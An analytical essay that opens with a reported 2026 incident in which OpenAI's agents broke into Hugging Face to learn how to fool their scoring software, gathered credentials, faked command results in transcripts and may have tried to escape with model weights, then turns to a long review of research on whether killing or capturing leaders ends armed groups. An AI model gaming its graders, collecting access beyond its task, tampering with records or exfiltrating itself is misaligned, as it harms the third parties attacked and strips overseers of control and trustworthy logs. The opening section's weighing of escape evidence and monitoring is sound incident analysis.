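The agents' apparent motives also make it less likely that they stole a copy of the model. OpenAI at first called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Neither aim requires a second copy of the model. But OpenAI also found that some agents drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A copy outside OpenAI's control could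 be useful in the same way.

People who wanted proof could point out that other reassuring assumptions about the incident had been wrong. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week late, although it would have seemed safe to assume that the company was watching a hacking test closely. By the time OpenAI found out, the agents had read hundreds of stored credentials. In earlier experiments, models had tried to copy their own weights. The commentators also argued that the company should bear the burden of proof, as companies do in other industries where a failure could kill people.

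Another worry was that an agent might escape without its weights. It could copy the small program that runs it to an outside machine, then use stolen credentials to call the model at OpenAI. This would be much easier than moving a terabyte of weights. But the agent would still have stopped when OpenAI switched off the model in July.

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor the accompanying blog post says whether any model weights leaked. The report says the incident did not affect customer data or how OpenAI's products worked, but that doesn't rule out a leak. The METR and Redwood investigation couldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI and the researchers had agreed to leave the extent of the security breach out of its scope, and the researchers received no transcripts of the July 19 break-in at OpenAI itself.

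In September, OpenAI said on its updates page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the attack was still the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models. It would presumably have ranked an escaped copy as more severe, so the statement is indirect evidence that it had found none. In November, OpenAI said it was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That should make another escape easier to catch, but it can't establish what left in July.

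The records of the incident may not be fully reliable. At least 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked results, where an agent had made one command look like another. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, and the researchers said they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results. The researchers also had so many transcripts that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

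It is unlikely that any weights leaked, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published evidence. Transcripts wouldn't be reliable proof, because the agents could tamper with some of what went into them. Better evidence would be the access records for the storage that held the checkpoints, the amount of data that left those machines between July 8 and July 20, and a list of what the stolen credentials gave access to. OpenAI could show these to an outside investigator without publishing them. The investigator would also need to check that the agents hadn't used their administrator access to alter the records.

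## Does killing or capturing a leader make an armed group collapse?

Nobody could tell how much OpenAI's agents had depended on their coordinators, because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. Researchers who study armed groups face the same difficulty. A rebel group whose leader has just died is often losing fighters, money and territory too, and it might have collapsed even if the leader had lived. But researchers have hundreds of cases to compare.

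Killing or capturing a leader is usually called decapitation. It became central to American policy after September 11, 2001, when senior officials in the Bush administration believed it was "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review (2021). Most academics were sceptical, and in 2009 the political scientist Jenna Jordan supported their view with a study in which groups had collapsed in only 17% of cases. In 2012 two articles in the same issue of *International Security* challenged her. Bryan Price, a US Army major, found that terrorist groups ended at several times the usual rate once they had lost a leader. Patrick Johnston of RAND found that governments fighting insurgents did much better in years when they killed or captured the leader than in years when they tried and failed.

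### Jordan's 298 cases

As a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, Jordan collected 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a terrorist group's leadership was targeted. She included both top leaders and people one step below them. She counted a case as a success if the group was inactive for two years after the attack, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. That happened in 17% of the cases, or about 50.

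This figure alone doesn't show whether decapitation works, since some groups would have collapsed anyway. So Jordan also looked at groups that had kept their leaders, and found that they were more likely to collapse than groups that had lost one. This was especially true of large, old and religious groups. She concluded that decapitation often prolongs a group's life. Hamas was one of her main examples. She told the magazine that going after the leaders of groups like Hamas emboldened the groups and could win them sympathy, locally and abroad.

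Sympathy for a dead leader may well help some groups recruit. But the same pattern could appear if decapitation had no effect at all, because groups that live longer have more time to lose a leader. Suppose that every group has a 10% chance of losing its leader each year, and that the loss makes no difference to how long the group lasts:

Chance that a group lasting 2 years loses a leader = 1 − 0.9² = 19%

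Chance that a group lasting 20 years loses a leader = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Most of the long-lived groups are among those that lost a leader, and most of the short-lived ones are among those that didn't, so comparing the two sets would make decapitation seem to keep groups alive. This would bias the numbers toward Jordan's result, but it's hard to say how much of the result it explains.

### Price's table

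Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* covers 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. To limit the sample to groups that posed a real threat, he included only those that had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, or that appeared on a major power's list of terrorist organisations. He counted a group as ended if it went two years without a violent attack. The table gives the share of groups that had ended by 2008.

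| Members | Ended, of those that lost a leader | Ended, of those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

These counts add up to 137 groups that had ended and 70 that were still active. Price's text gives 131 and 76 instead. Those are the numbers of groups that did and did not lose a leader, so he may have mixed up the two pairs.

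In the raw comparison, groups that lost a leader were 13 percentage points more likely to end. Part of that gap comes from size. Groups with fewer than 100 members ended most often, and they make up 28% of the groups that lost a leader but 14% of the others. If both columns had the same mix of sizes, the gap would shrink to about 10 points. Some rows also cover very few groups. Only six of the largest groups lost a leader, and they ended slightly less often than the rest of the largest groups. If one more of the six had ended, their rate would have been 83%, higher than that of the rest.

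Adjusting for size doesn't correct for how long each group existed. As in the earlier example, long-lived groups have more years in which to lose a leader, which makes decapitation look useless. New groups distort the table in the opposite direction. A group that made its first attack in 2006 had only two years to lose a leader or end, so it probably appears among the survivors that kept their leaders, which makes decapitation look more effective than it is. The table doesn't show which distortion is larger.

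States also choose whom to target, which creates what researchers call a selection effect. A government may find it easiest to catch the leader of a group that is already falling apart, because disillusioned members are willing to inform on him. Decapitation would then seem to cause collapses that were coming anyway. Or the government may assign its best spies and soldiers to the most dangerous group, which is also the hardest to destroy, and decapitation would seem to fail.

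### Counting year by year

Price handled the problem of time with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. It relies on the hazard, the rate at which active groups end. If 100 groups are active at the start of a year and two end during it, the hazard is about 2% a year. A hazard ratio is one hazard divided by another. If the hazard is 2% for groups that still have their leaders and the ratio is 3.6, about 7% of groups that have lost a leader will end each year.

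A group that loses its leader in its eighth year counts among the groups with leaders for the first seven years and among those without from then on. Its early survival therefore doesn't make decapitation look harmless. Price used the Cox model, the most common form of this analysis:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

h(t) is a group's hazard t years after its first attack, and h₀(t) is the hazard at the same age for a group with its leader in place. x is 1 if the group has lost a leader and 0 if it hasn't, so e^β is the hazard ratio for losing one. Groups that lose a leader end sooner if the ratio is above 1 and last longer if it is below 1. In the full model, Price added similar terms to adjust for a group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and political system of the state it was fighting.

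He found ratios between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he let the effect of losing a leader last indefinitely, for two years or only for the year in which it happened. These ratios compare the rates at which groups ended. They can't mean that decapitated groups were 3.6 times as likely to have ended by 2008, because 58% of the other groups had also ended by then.

Many groups can survive the loss of a leader even when the hazard ratio is high. If groups that kept their leaders had a 2% chance of ending each year, 82 of 100 would still be active after ten years. With a hazard ratio of 3.6, 48 of 100 groups that had lost a leader would also still be active. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 decapitated groups ended within two years of the loss.

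Losing a leader early does far more damage. When Price let the effect change over time, he got this formula:

Hazard ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

He reads t as the group's age, so the ratio falls by about 7% a year.

| Years since the group's first attack | Hazard ratio for losing a leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 |

Price wrote that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years. His formula still gives a ratio of 2 at that age, so he presumably meant that the margin of error by then includes 1. Few groups get that old, so the estimates for old groups are imprecise. Al-Qaida was more than twenty years old when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, so Price expected the death to harm it much less than it would have in its early years. Jordan made a similar forecast in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, based on a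 theory of organisational resilience that she developed later.

Price also argued that removing a leader works only if the leader matters to the organisation and is hard to replace. He thought terrorist groups were vulnerable because they are violent and secretive, and depend on shared beliefs more than on profit. Members follow a leader who inspires them, the leader avoids writing down how the group works, and any deputy he trains might overthrow him. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, feared a coup so much that he prepared no successor. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but Price thought they replaced bosses easily because the job pays well.

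### Were the groups already failing?

Survival analysis can't show whether states targeted groups that were already about to collapse. Price tried to check this by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. A government may time a raid for when a group is weak, but cancer and plane crashes don't depend on how well the group is doing. If groups also ended sooner after such deaths, that would suggest that losing a leader itself harms a group.

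The hazard ratio for these deaths was 2.5. If the deaths had no effect, a result at least that strong would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. Price had at most 16 such deaths in his data, and no group ended in the same year as one of them. The ratio is also lower than any of his main estimates for decapitation. That may be because a state that kills a leader usually attacks the rest of the group too. It may also be because leaders who live long enough to die of illness tend to run older groups, which by Price's formula are less affected by losing a leader.

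Price also looked at other changes of leader. When he counted only the year of the change, the ratio was 7.2 for decapitation, 5.8 when the group threw its leader out and 4.7 when the leader resigned, and the differences between the three could be due to chance. He took this to mean that a state might hasten a group's end without killing anyone, for instance by encouraging its factions to fight. But members often overthrow a leader because the group is already doing badly, so these figures are much more open to the selection problem than those for natural deaths.

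### Hits and near misses

A better test compares successful attempts to kill or capture a leader with failed ones. Suppose governments tend to target leaders whose groups are already in trouble. Each of these groups has a 40% chance of ending that year whatever happens to its leader, compared with 10% for groups whose leaders aren't targeted. A researcher who compared the two kinds of group would conclude that decapitation raised the chance of ending by 30 percentage points, even though it had no effect. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones would give 40% for both. This comparison works as long as luck determines which attempts succeed.

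In *Hit or Miss?* (2007, final version 2009), the economists Jones and Olken applied this method to assassination attempts on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) counts 298 attempts, of which 59 succeeded (the match with Jordan's 298 cases is a coincidence). When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than when the autocrat survived an attempt, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?*. The deaths of democratic leaders didn't substantially change their countries' institutions. Killing a leader also made small conflicts more intense, but may have ended large ones sooner.

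Jones and Olken showed how to separate the effect of a leader's death from the circumstances that led someone to attempt the killing. Their work doesn't address whether groups collapse, since a country still exists after its president dies, but Johnston applied their idea to guerrilla wars.

Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* gives examples of how much luck can affect attempts to kill a leader. In 1916 a team working for the US Army got into the Mexican rebel leader Pancho Villa's camp and poisoned his coffee, but he reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. In Chechnya, Russian agents allegedly hid explosives in the car that was to take the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference, but his plans changed shortly beforehand and he rode with another driver.

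Johnston searched news reports for attempts on the top leaders of insurgent groups in 90 wars between 1975 and 2003. He left out plots that were only rumoured and operations where the leader got away before the attempt began. That left 118 attempts, of which 46 (39%) removed the leader. He then compared the years when an attempt succeeded with the years when every attempt failed.

In years with a successful attempt, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end, with a margin of error from about 12 to 43 points. The government was 32 points more likely to win, with a margin from about 18 to 46. Johnston's averages for short and long wars imply that governments won in about 15 of the 44 years with a successful attempt and in 1 of the 58 years in which every attempt failed. Governments therefore still failed to win in about two-thirds of the years in which they removed a leader. Johnston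 wrote that decapitation was usually not enough by itself and worked better as part of a wider campaign.

The gap could exist because botched raids make people angry and help the insurgents, even if removing the leader achieves nothing. To check, Johnston compared both outcomes with years without any attempt, adjusting for differences such as the wealth of the country. Compared with those years, a success raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points. A failure lowered it by between 1 and 3 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. If 39% of attempts succeed and add 28 points, and the rest subtract 2, the average attempt adds only about 10.

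The method is less convincing for guerrillas than for presidents. Chance may decide whether a bullet hits a president, but whether soldiers reach a rebel leader's camp depends partly on who controls the countryside around it. Raids and sweeps killed or captured the leader 64% of the time, and bombs only 29%. Johnston's results held when he compared similar attempts, which answers some of this concern. He also compared the wars in which attempts succeeded with the others in the year before, looking at the government's wealth and degree of democracy, the country's population, the number of soldiers, the height of the terrain and the distance from the capital. Only population came close to a significant difference. However, none of these factors measures which side was winning.

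Angolan troops killed Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the rebel movement UNITA, in February 2002, and the war ended within weeks. Johnston lists Savimbi among the successful decapitations. His death may have made peace possible, but UNITA had been losing ground for years, which was part of the reason the army could reach him. Because Johnston recorded outcomes by calendar year, his data can't separate a victory that followed a leader's death from one already under way.

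### Jordan's review

In October 2012 Jordan reviewed her two critics' articles for H-Diplo, an online network of historians and political scientists (Jordan 2012, *Article Review 15*). She called them two of the most sophisticated articles on the subject and wrote that they had "changed the debate", but she also raised many objections.

She mainly objected that Price's theory treats all terrorist groups alike. It assumes they are all secretive, dependent on charisma and driven by shared beliefs, so it can't explain why some survive losing a leader and others don't. Many groups also don't fit that description. Captured documents show that al-Qaida in Iraq had become quite bureaucratic despite the risk, and some groups pay their members. Over time, rules and routines can replace a founder's charisma. Her criticism is fair, but Price's hazard ratios don't depend on his theory.

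She also questioned how long after a leader's death a group's fate can still be attributed to it. Only 30% of Price's decapitated groups ended within two years, and if another ended ten years after losing its leader, something else was probably responsible. This objection is strongest against the version of Price's model in which the effect never stops. Decapitated groups still ended at a higher rate when he counted the effect only in the year of the loss or only for two years.

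Much of Jordan's criticism of Johnston concerned his choice of cases. Most terrorism datasets include only groups that attack civilians, but Johnston's didn't have this requirement, so he was studying a partly different set of organisations. His data ended in 2003, which left out many later attempts. Many of those removed a leader without destroying the group or even weakening it much. He also counted only top leaders, which Jordan thought could bias the results towards success, especially for insurgent groups, where the top leader may matter more. A government may also have killed several deputies before it reached the leader, in which case the study attributes the effect of the whole campaign to the leader's death.

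Jordan also argued that failed attempts are a poor substitute for cases where a group was left alone. A group whose leader escaped this year may have lost another leader before, and a failed strike can kill civilians and give their relatives a reason for revenge. She wrote that testing whether decapitation works as a policy requires following groups that never lost a leader. Johnston had partly done this by including years without an attempt, but some of those years came from groups that had lost leaders earlier.

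The two critics also disagreed with each other about age. Price and Jordan had both found that decapitation does little to groups more than about twenty years old. Johnston found a larger effect in wars that had lasted more than ten years (46 points) than in shorter ones (28 points). He suggested that losing a leader might break the morale of people who had been fighting for a long time. Jordan replied that Johnston might have got a different answer if he had divided the long wars into more age groups. The 46-point figure is also based on very little data. It seems to come from five government victories in eleven years with a successful attempt.

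The review appeared without a response from either author, but both had already criticized Jordan's earlier study in their articles. Price thought her two-year limit was too strict, and compared it to judging chemotherapy by how patients feel during treatment. Johnston complained that researchers had looked only at cases where the leader died or went to prison. This was unfair to Jordan, who had also studied groups that kept their leaders.

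### Why the studies disagree

| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 cases of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 118 attempts in 90 guerrilla wars, 1975–2003 |
| Leaders | Top leaders and the level below | Top leaders only | Top leaders only |
| Success | The group is inactive for two years afterwards | The group ends, however long that takes | The war ends, or the government wins, in the same year |
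| Comparison | Groups that lost no leader | Groups of the same age that had lost no leader | Years in which every attempt failed |
| Main result | 17% of cases succeeded | Hazard 3.6 to 6.7 times as high | War 27 points likelier to end, government 32 points likelier to win |

Jordan's 17% is a share of cases, while Price counted groups. The two differ because one group can lose many leaders. According to Johnston's list, the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria lost five leaders between 1992 and 2002. If the fifth loss had ended the group, Jordan would count four failures and one success, a 20% success rate. Price would count one group that lost its leaders and ended.

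Price's own data give almost the same figure as Jordan's if one counts them her way. His groups had 204 leader losses between them, and 40 groups ended within two years of one:

40 ÷ 204 ≈ 20%

This isn't exactly the same as Jordan's test, which, as the magazine describes it, required a group to become inactive at once. (Price describes Jordan's as a looser test of whether the group survived for more than two years.) Even so, both seem to have found much the same result, with most groups still active two years after losing a leader.

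Counting cases rather than groups also limits the success rate. Suppose a researcher collected 1,000 cases involving 180 groups. If each collapse counts as a success for only one case, the rate can't exceed 18%, even if every group collapsed after it last lost a leader. Such a low rate partly reflects how often states targeted the same groups.

The real disagreement is over whether groups would have lasted longer with their leaders in place, and Price and Johnston have the better evidence. Price compared groups of the same age, and Johnston compared groups whose leaders had all been under attack. Jordan's comparison may be skewed because durable groups have more time to lose a leader. The selection problem makes the size of the effect uncertain, and Price and Johnston may both have overstated it. But selection would have to explain nearly all of the effect they found for decapitation to look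 useless, and more than all of it for decapitation to look harmful.

Jordan counted a broader set of leaders, which probably also lowered the success rate she found. A deputy is usually easier to replace than the top leader, so fewer groups should collapse after a deputy's death. Her separate work on groups that survived, some of which later carried out more attacks or deadlier ones, adds to the case against the policy but isn't evidence about whether groups collapse.

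Whether a group has ended is less certain than the percentages suggest. In 1971 the authorities in Sri Lanka captured Rohana Wijeweera, leader of the communist JVP movement. His deputies failed to carry out the uprising he had planned, and the government quickly defeated it. Price counts a group as ended after two years without an attack, so the JVP would have counted as ended by the mid-1970s. But in 1987 it rose against the government again, still led by Wijeweera.

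## When a group survives the loss of its leader, does it do less harm?

Most of the groups that Jordan and Price studied were still active two years after losing a leader. Studies of collapse can't show how much harm these groups did afterward, because they record only whether a group still exists. A group would count as a survivor whether it cut its attacks from a hundred a year to one or doubled them.

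Degradation means that a group survives but does less harm, or causes it less effectively. Losing a leader could have this effect, but it could also make a group more violent. Researchers have four main explanations for what happens, and each predicts a different pattern.

| What the group loses | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Skill and coordination | Fewer attacks, or attacks that fail or kill fewer people |
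| Restraint from above | More attacks of kinds the leader disliked, such as those on civilians |
| Unity | Splinter groups that carry out attacks of their own |
| A settled order of command | Killings among would-be successors, and by rivals who see an opening |

Most of the evidence comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan and from Mexico's war on its drug cartels.

### The week of a drone strike

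Since 2004 the CIA has carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, nearly all in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where al-Qaida, the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) and the Haqqani network had bases. Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), followed the region's seven districts week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They compared weeks with and without drone strikes in the same district, and adjusted for anything that affected the whole region in a given week.

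The CIA sent drones where militants were active, so strikes and attacks would tend to rise together even if the strikes worked. Johnston and Sarbahi answer that the exact week of a strike depends partly on luck. Clouds can hide a target, which is why Osama bin Laden once advised his men to stay in their safe houses on clear days. The drones may also be needed in another war zone, or an official who has to approve the strike may be away.

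A district suffered 0.88 militant attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a drone strike, about 23% fewer. The attacks also killed and injured fewer people. All the article's figures show declines, but the size is hard to determine because the article also describes the drop in attacks as about five percentage points. For deaths and injuries, it gives a fall of nearly 25 points in one sentence and a fall from 2.77 to 1.73 a week, or 38%, in another. Militants didn't seem to be moving their attacks to neighbouring areas, since violence also fell slightly within 25 kilometres of the districts that drones had struck.

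Drones killed about 40 people listed as senior leaders during the study period. Each of these deaths was associated with a further drop in attacks, about one and a half times as large as the drop associated with the strike itself, though the remaining attacks were not clearly less deadly. This is the best evidence here that a group loses skill and coordination when its leader dies. But attacks also fell in weeks when a strike killed no leader, so part of the effect has another cause, probably that militants hide when they know drones are overhead.

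Johnston and Sarbahi don't claim that any of this lasts beyond the week of the strike. A cell that postponed a bombing for ten days would produce the same result as a cell that gave it up. Mahmood and Jetter (2019) studied 420 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016, using wind as a source of random variation. Their results suggest that, in general, the strikes encouraged terrorism instead of reducing it.

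### The six months after a leader's death

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2021) focused specifically on leaders and followed the effects for longer. It covered 13 groups from 2004 to 2015 and, like Johnston's study of guerrilla wars, compared successful attempts on leaders with failed ones.

Rigterink first had to decide who counted as a leader, because news reports tend to overstate the rank of people killed by drones. The reports she used described 137 strikes as aimed at a named leader. A Stanford University project that profiles militant groups independently of the strikes identified the target as a leader in only 45 of these. Drones killed the leader in 15 of the 45 cases and missed in the other 30. In the misses, the leader had already left or hadn't yet arrived, was only wounded, or was wrongly reported dead at first. The hits and misses were alike in nearly every respect she checked,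 including earlier military action and peace agreements. The exception was that hits became more common over time, so she adjusted for the month.

Her model estimates a coefficient b for each month, which converts into a percentage as follows:

Change in attacks = e^b − 1

In the third month after a strike, groups whose leader had died carried out about 70% more attacks than groups whose leader had escaped (b = 0.533).

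| Months after the strike | Attacks after a hit, compared with a miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | +35% |
| 1 | +23% |
| 2 | +48% |
| 3 | +70% |
| 4 | +13% |
| 5 | +10% |
| 6 | +53% |

In the seven months after a leader was killed, groups carried out an average of 36% more attacks than after a missed attempt, or roughly two or three extra attacks a month on top of about seven. The effect was gone after the seventh month. Only the increases in months two, three and six are large enough to stand out from chance individually, but all seven are positive, and results this strong would turn up about 2% of the time if killing a leader made no difference. Missed attempts had no detectable effect of their own.

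The groups don't seem to have simply brought forward attacks they had already planned. If they had, attacks should have dropped below normal later, and Rigterink found no significant drop in months eight to fifteen.

The result depends heavily on which attacks count as al-Qaida's. Six of the 15 hits killed al-Qaida leaders, and Rigterink counted the attacks of all al-Qaida's branches, including those in Yemen, Iraq and North Africa. Of those 1,849 attacks, al-Qaida's core organisation and its branch in the Indian subcontinent carried out 44. When she counted only those 44, the increase after a hit disappeared. She writes that readers who reject her grouping may have to conclude that killing a leader doesn't change the number of attacks.

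Rigterink has reasons for the grouping, since al-Qaida's leaders in Pakistan tried to control the branches and some branch leaders were in Pakistan at times. But she also reports that al-Qaida in Iraq ignored orders to stop beheadings. A leader's death can't remove control he never had, so the Iraqi branch, at least, fits her explanation badly. The branches were also fighting their own wars. Her result held up when she checked for regional trends, but six deaths in Pakistan are still a weak basis for explaining violence in Yemen.

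The grouping helps reconcile her findings with those of Johnston and Sarbahi. In her data, attacks inside Pakistan did not rise after a leader's death, and in the fourth month they were about 20% lower than after a miss. Nearly all the increase came from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. So a strike may suppress nearby attacks for a week, while a leader's death leads to more attacks far away some months later. Someone who looked only at the tribal areas would see the decrease but not the increase elsewhere.

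### Were the leaders holding their men back?

Rigterink thinks that the attacks increased because new leaders had less control over their members. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who wants something different. A long-serving terrorist leader may have learned that killing civilians reduces public support for the group, while a young fighter may care more about revenge, loot or promotion. To control him, the leader has to send orders and punish disobedience, and both make the leader easier to find. A successor starts with less authority, and his predecessor's fate gives him a reason to limit contact with his members.

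There is some direct evidence that leaders are less violent than their followers. Rigterink cites a study that found this among more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States. She also cites intercepted letters in which al-Qaida's leaders told affiliates to kill fewer Muslim civilians. In another of her examples, imprisoning a Hamas leader weakened the checks on who could order suicide bombings, and more bombings followed.

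Abrahms and Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, found that militant groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region became much less selective about whom they attacked after drone strikes weakened their leaders. They also examined the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s. In their account, low-level members already had reasons to attack civilians, and pressure on the leaders gave them the chance.

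In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared what groups did after successful and failed attempts to kill their leaders. After successful attempts, the groups shifted from military targets towards civilian ones. A loss of skill might produce the same shift, because civilians are easier to attack than soldiers. Abrahms and Mierau favour a loss of restraint as the explanation, and cite cases in which Taliban leaders tried and failed to stop their men from attacking civilians indiscriminately.

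Rigterink set out to fix a weakness in their data. The source lumped several groups together as "Taliban", so they had to treat all the militants in the region as one organisation, and their analysis stopped in 2011. Since hits became more common over the years, any unrelated trend towards attacking civilians would look like an effect of the hits.

Rigterink followed each group separately and also found more attacks on civilians after a hit. This adds almost nothing to her main result, because nearly every attack in her data counted as an attack on civilian targets, so that count had to rise when the total did. The average group carried out 5.07 attacks a month, and 5.06 of them were in this category (an attack can have more than one kind of target).

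Rigterink's figures for unclaimed attacks are more useful. A leader who can't prevent an attack he considers harmful may refuse to take credit for it, and unclaimed attacks did rise after a hit. But claimed attacks rose too, and attacks on military targets went up by 70 to 80% in the three months when total attacks rose most. Lost restraint doesn't explain why a group would attack more soldiers and claim more attacks. A wish for revenge, or to show that the group was still dangerous, explains this better, and Rigterink accepts that it may be part of the answer. Her numbers look more like a general increase in attacks than a shift from soldiers to civilians.

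The findings give little support to the idea that groups lose skill when their leaders die. Attacks failed about as often afterward as before, and they didn't consistently kill or injure fewer people.

Abrahms makes an exception for Islamic State. He told Northeastern University, in *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), that leaders of militant groups often restrain the lower ranks, but that Islamic State is "maximally extreme". He considered strikes on its leaders effective because they had no moderating influence.

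### Splits and successors

Rigterink also looked for signs that groups were breaking up, using as a proxy the first recorded attack by any small group affiliated with one of the 13 groups she studied. Compared with after a miss, such attacks were less likely in the month after a hit, then 8 to 14 percentage points more likely in months three to five. That delay would fit a faction needing a few months to organise. Fighting among militants also increased in the third month, but her data include only forty such incidents, and the groups whose leaders were killed already differed from the others on this measure before the strike.

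The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) is an example of what these numbers may represent. It began in 2007 as an alliance of some 40 militant leaders and their followers under Baitullah Mehsud. A drone killed him in August 2009, and two of his commanders, Hakimullah Mehsud and Waliur Rehman, fought bitterly over who would succeed him. Hakimullah won and led the group until a drone killed him in November 2013, when he was reportedly ready to begin peace talks with the Pakistani government. After his death the group split over whether to hold the talks, and its attacks increased sharply. Killing a leader can therefore remove the one person who might have been able to make the others stop.

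Losing a leader can damage a group in ways that the number of attacks doesn't show. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022) found in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* that a militant group's alliances are more likely to end after it loses its leader, especially its founder. Allies make groups more capable and more deadly, so a group could be weaker for years after the loss, even if the first few months were violent.

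### Mexico's drug cartels

In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón of Mexico sent 6,500 federal troops to the state of Michoacán and declared war on the drug cartels. His government targeted their bosses, or kingpins, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of the 37 most wanted. By the end of 2010 the national homicide rate was 150% higher than before the war.

Critics blamed the captures for the killings. The president's defenders replied that the government intervened where cartels were already fighting, so the violence had led to the captures. Two research teams tried to settle the dispute with monthly death records.

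The economists Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, a working paper that the Journal of Health Economics published in 2018, used the fact that the five cartels operating at the start of the war lost their first kingpin at different times. The Gulf cartel lost a lieutenant in August 2007, and the other four lost top leaders during 2008. Lindo and Padilla-Romo mapped where each cartel had operated before the war. They then compared how homicides changed in municipalities whose cartel had just lost a kingpin and in those whose cartel hadn't, or that had no cartel. The working paper gives these estimates:

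| Municipality | Rise in the homicide rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Where the capture took place | 80% | For at least a year |
| Next to it, with the same cartel present | 30% | First six months, then fading |
| Further away, with the same cartel present | 18% | After a year or more |
| Next to it, without that cartel | Little or none | |

In the last row, the violence followed the organisation that had lost its leader. If soldiers arriving in the area had stirred it up, it should have spread to all the neighbours. Homicides also showed no unusual rise before the captures, and the first big military operations of the war did not raise them by themselves. Domestic violence and infant mortality didn't change after a capture, so these places weren't getting worse in general. The main weakness is that the analysis depends on five captures, and something else could have happened around the same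 time as one or two of them.

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) covers more cases. Between December 2006 and the end of 2010, the government captured or killed 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants in 73 municipalities. For each municipality, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of untouched municipalities chosen to match its homicides over the previous five and a half years. If the two moved together until a capture or killing and diverged afterwards, that event is a plausible cause. The researchers left out Ciudad Juárez, which alone accounted for a fifth of the country's drug-related killings and could have dominated the results.

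The government's figures on drug-related killings began only in December 2006, so the team needed a substitute measure for earlier years. They tried more than a million combinations of age and sex and found that killings of men aged 15 to 39 tracked the official figures best.

Removing a leader increased these killings, mostly in the first six months, and increased homicides among everyone else for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places important for transporting drugs, such as ports, border crossings and towns on major highways. The violence also spread to neighbouring municipalities, particularly those on the same routes. The team could follow only 8 of the 18 leader cases for more than a year, so the data can't show whether the increase eventually reversed.

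Calderón and colleagues think the difference in timing reflects different causes. A burst of killings among young men fits a fight for control, either among the boss's subordinates or between his cartel and a rival that wants its routes. Their other explanation, which resembles lost restraint, is that a local cell cut off from the boss may turn to kidnapping and extortion, because it can do these on its own, while smuggling drugs over long distances requires a network. The victims are then ordinary residents, and the problem lasts as long as the cell does. The evidence for this is indirect, since death certificates record the victim's age and sex but not the killer's motive, and many men under 40 have no connection to cartels.

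*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* proposes a different sequence for Mexico, in which removing a leader weakens a criminal group and reduces violence until the group breaks up. Calderón and colleagues found violence rising within the first six months, so any lull would be short. According to the Mexico Violence Resource Project, killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, while removing mid-ranking members may briefly reduce it. The project also notes that once criminal groups are fragmented enough, further splits may not make things worse.

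Cartels also do harm by smuggling, and a cartel might smuggle less while its members fight over who leads it. The same capture could therefore have hurt the cartel's business while making Mexican towns more dangerous, but we can't tell from homicide records whether it did.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On February 28, 2026, an attack killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Iran kept fighting its war with the United States and Israel, and within days its drones hit Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf.

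Iran had prepared for such a loss. Its constitution lets a council of three run the country until the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chooses a new leader. The assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force that answers to the supreme leader rather than the elected president, had reorganised years earlier into provincial commands that could carry on without orders from Tehran. After Khamenei's death the Guards became more powerful.

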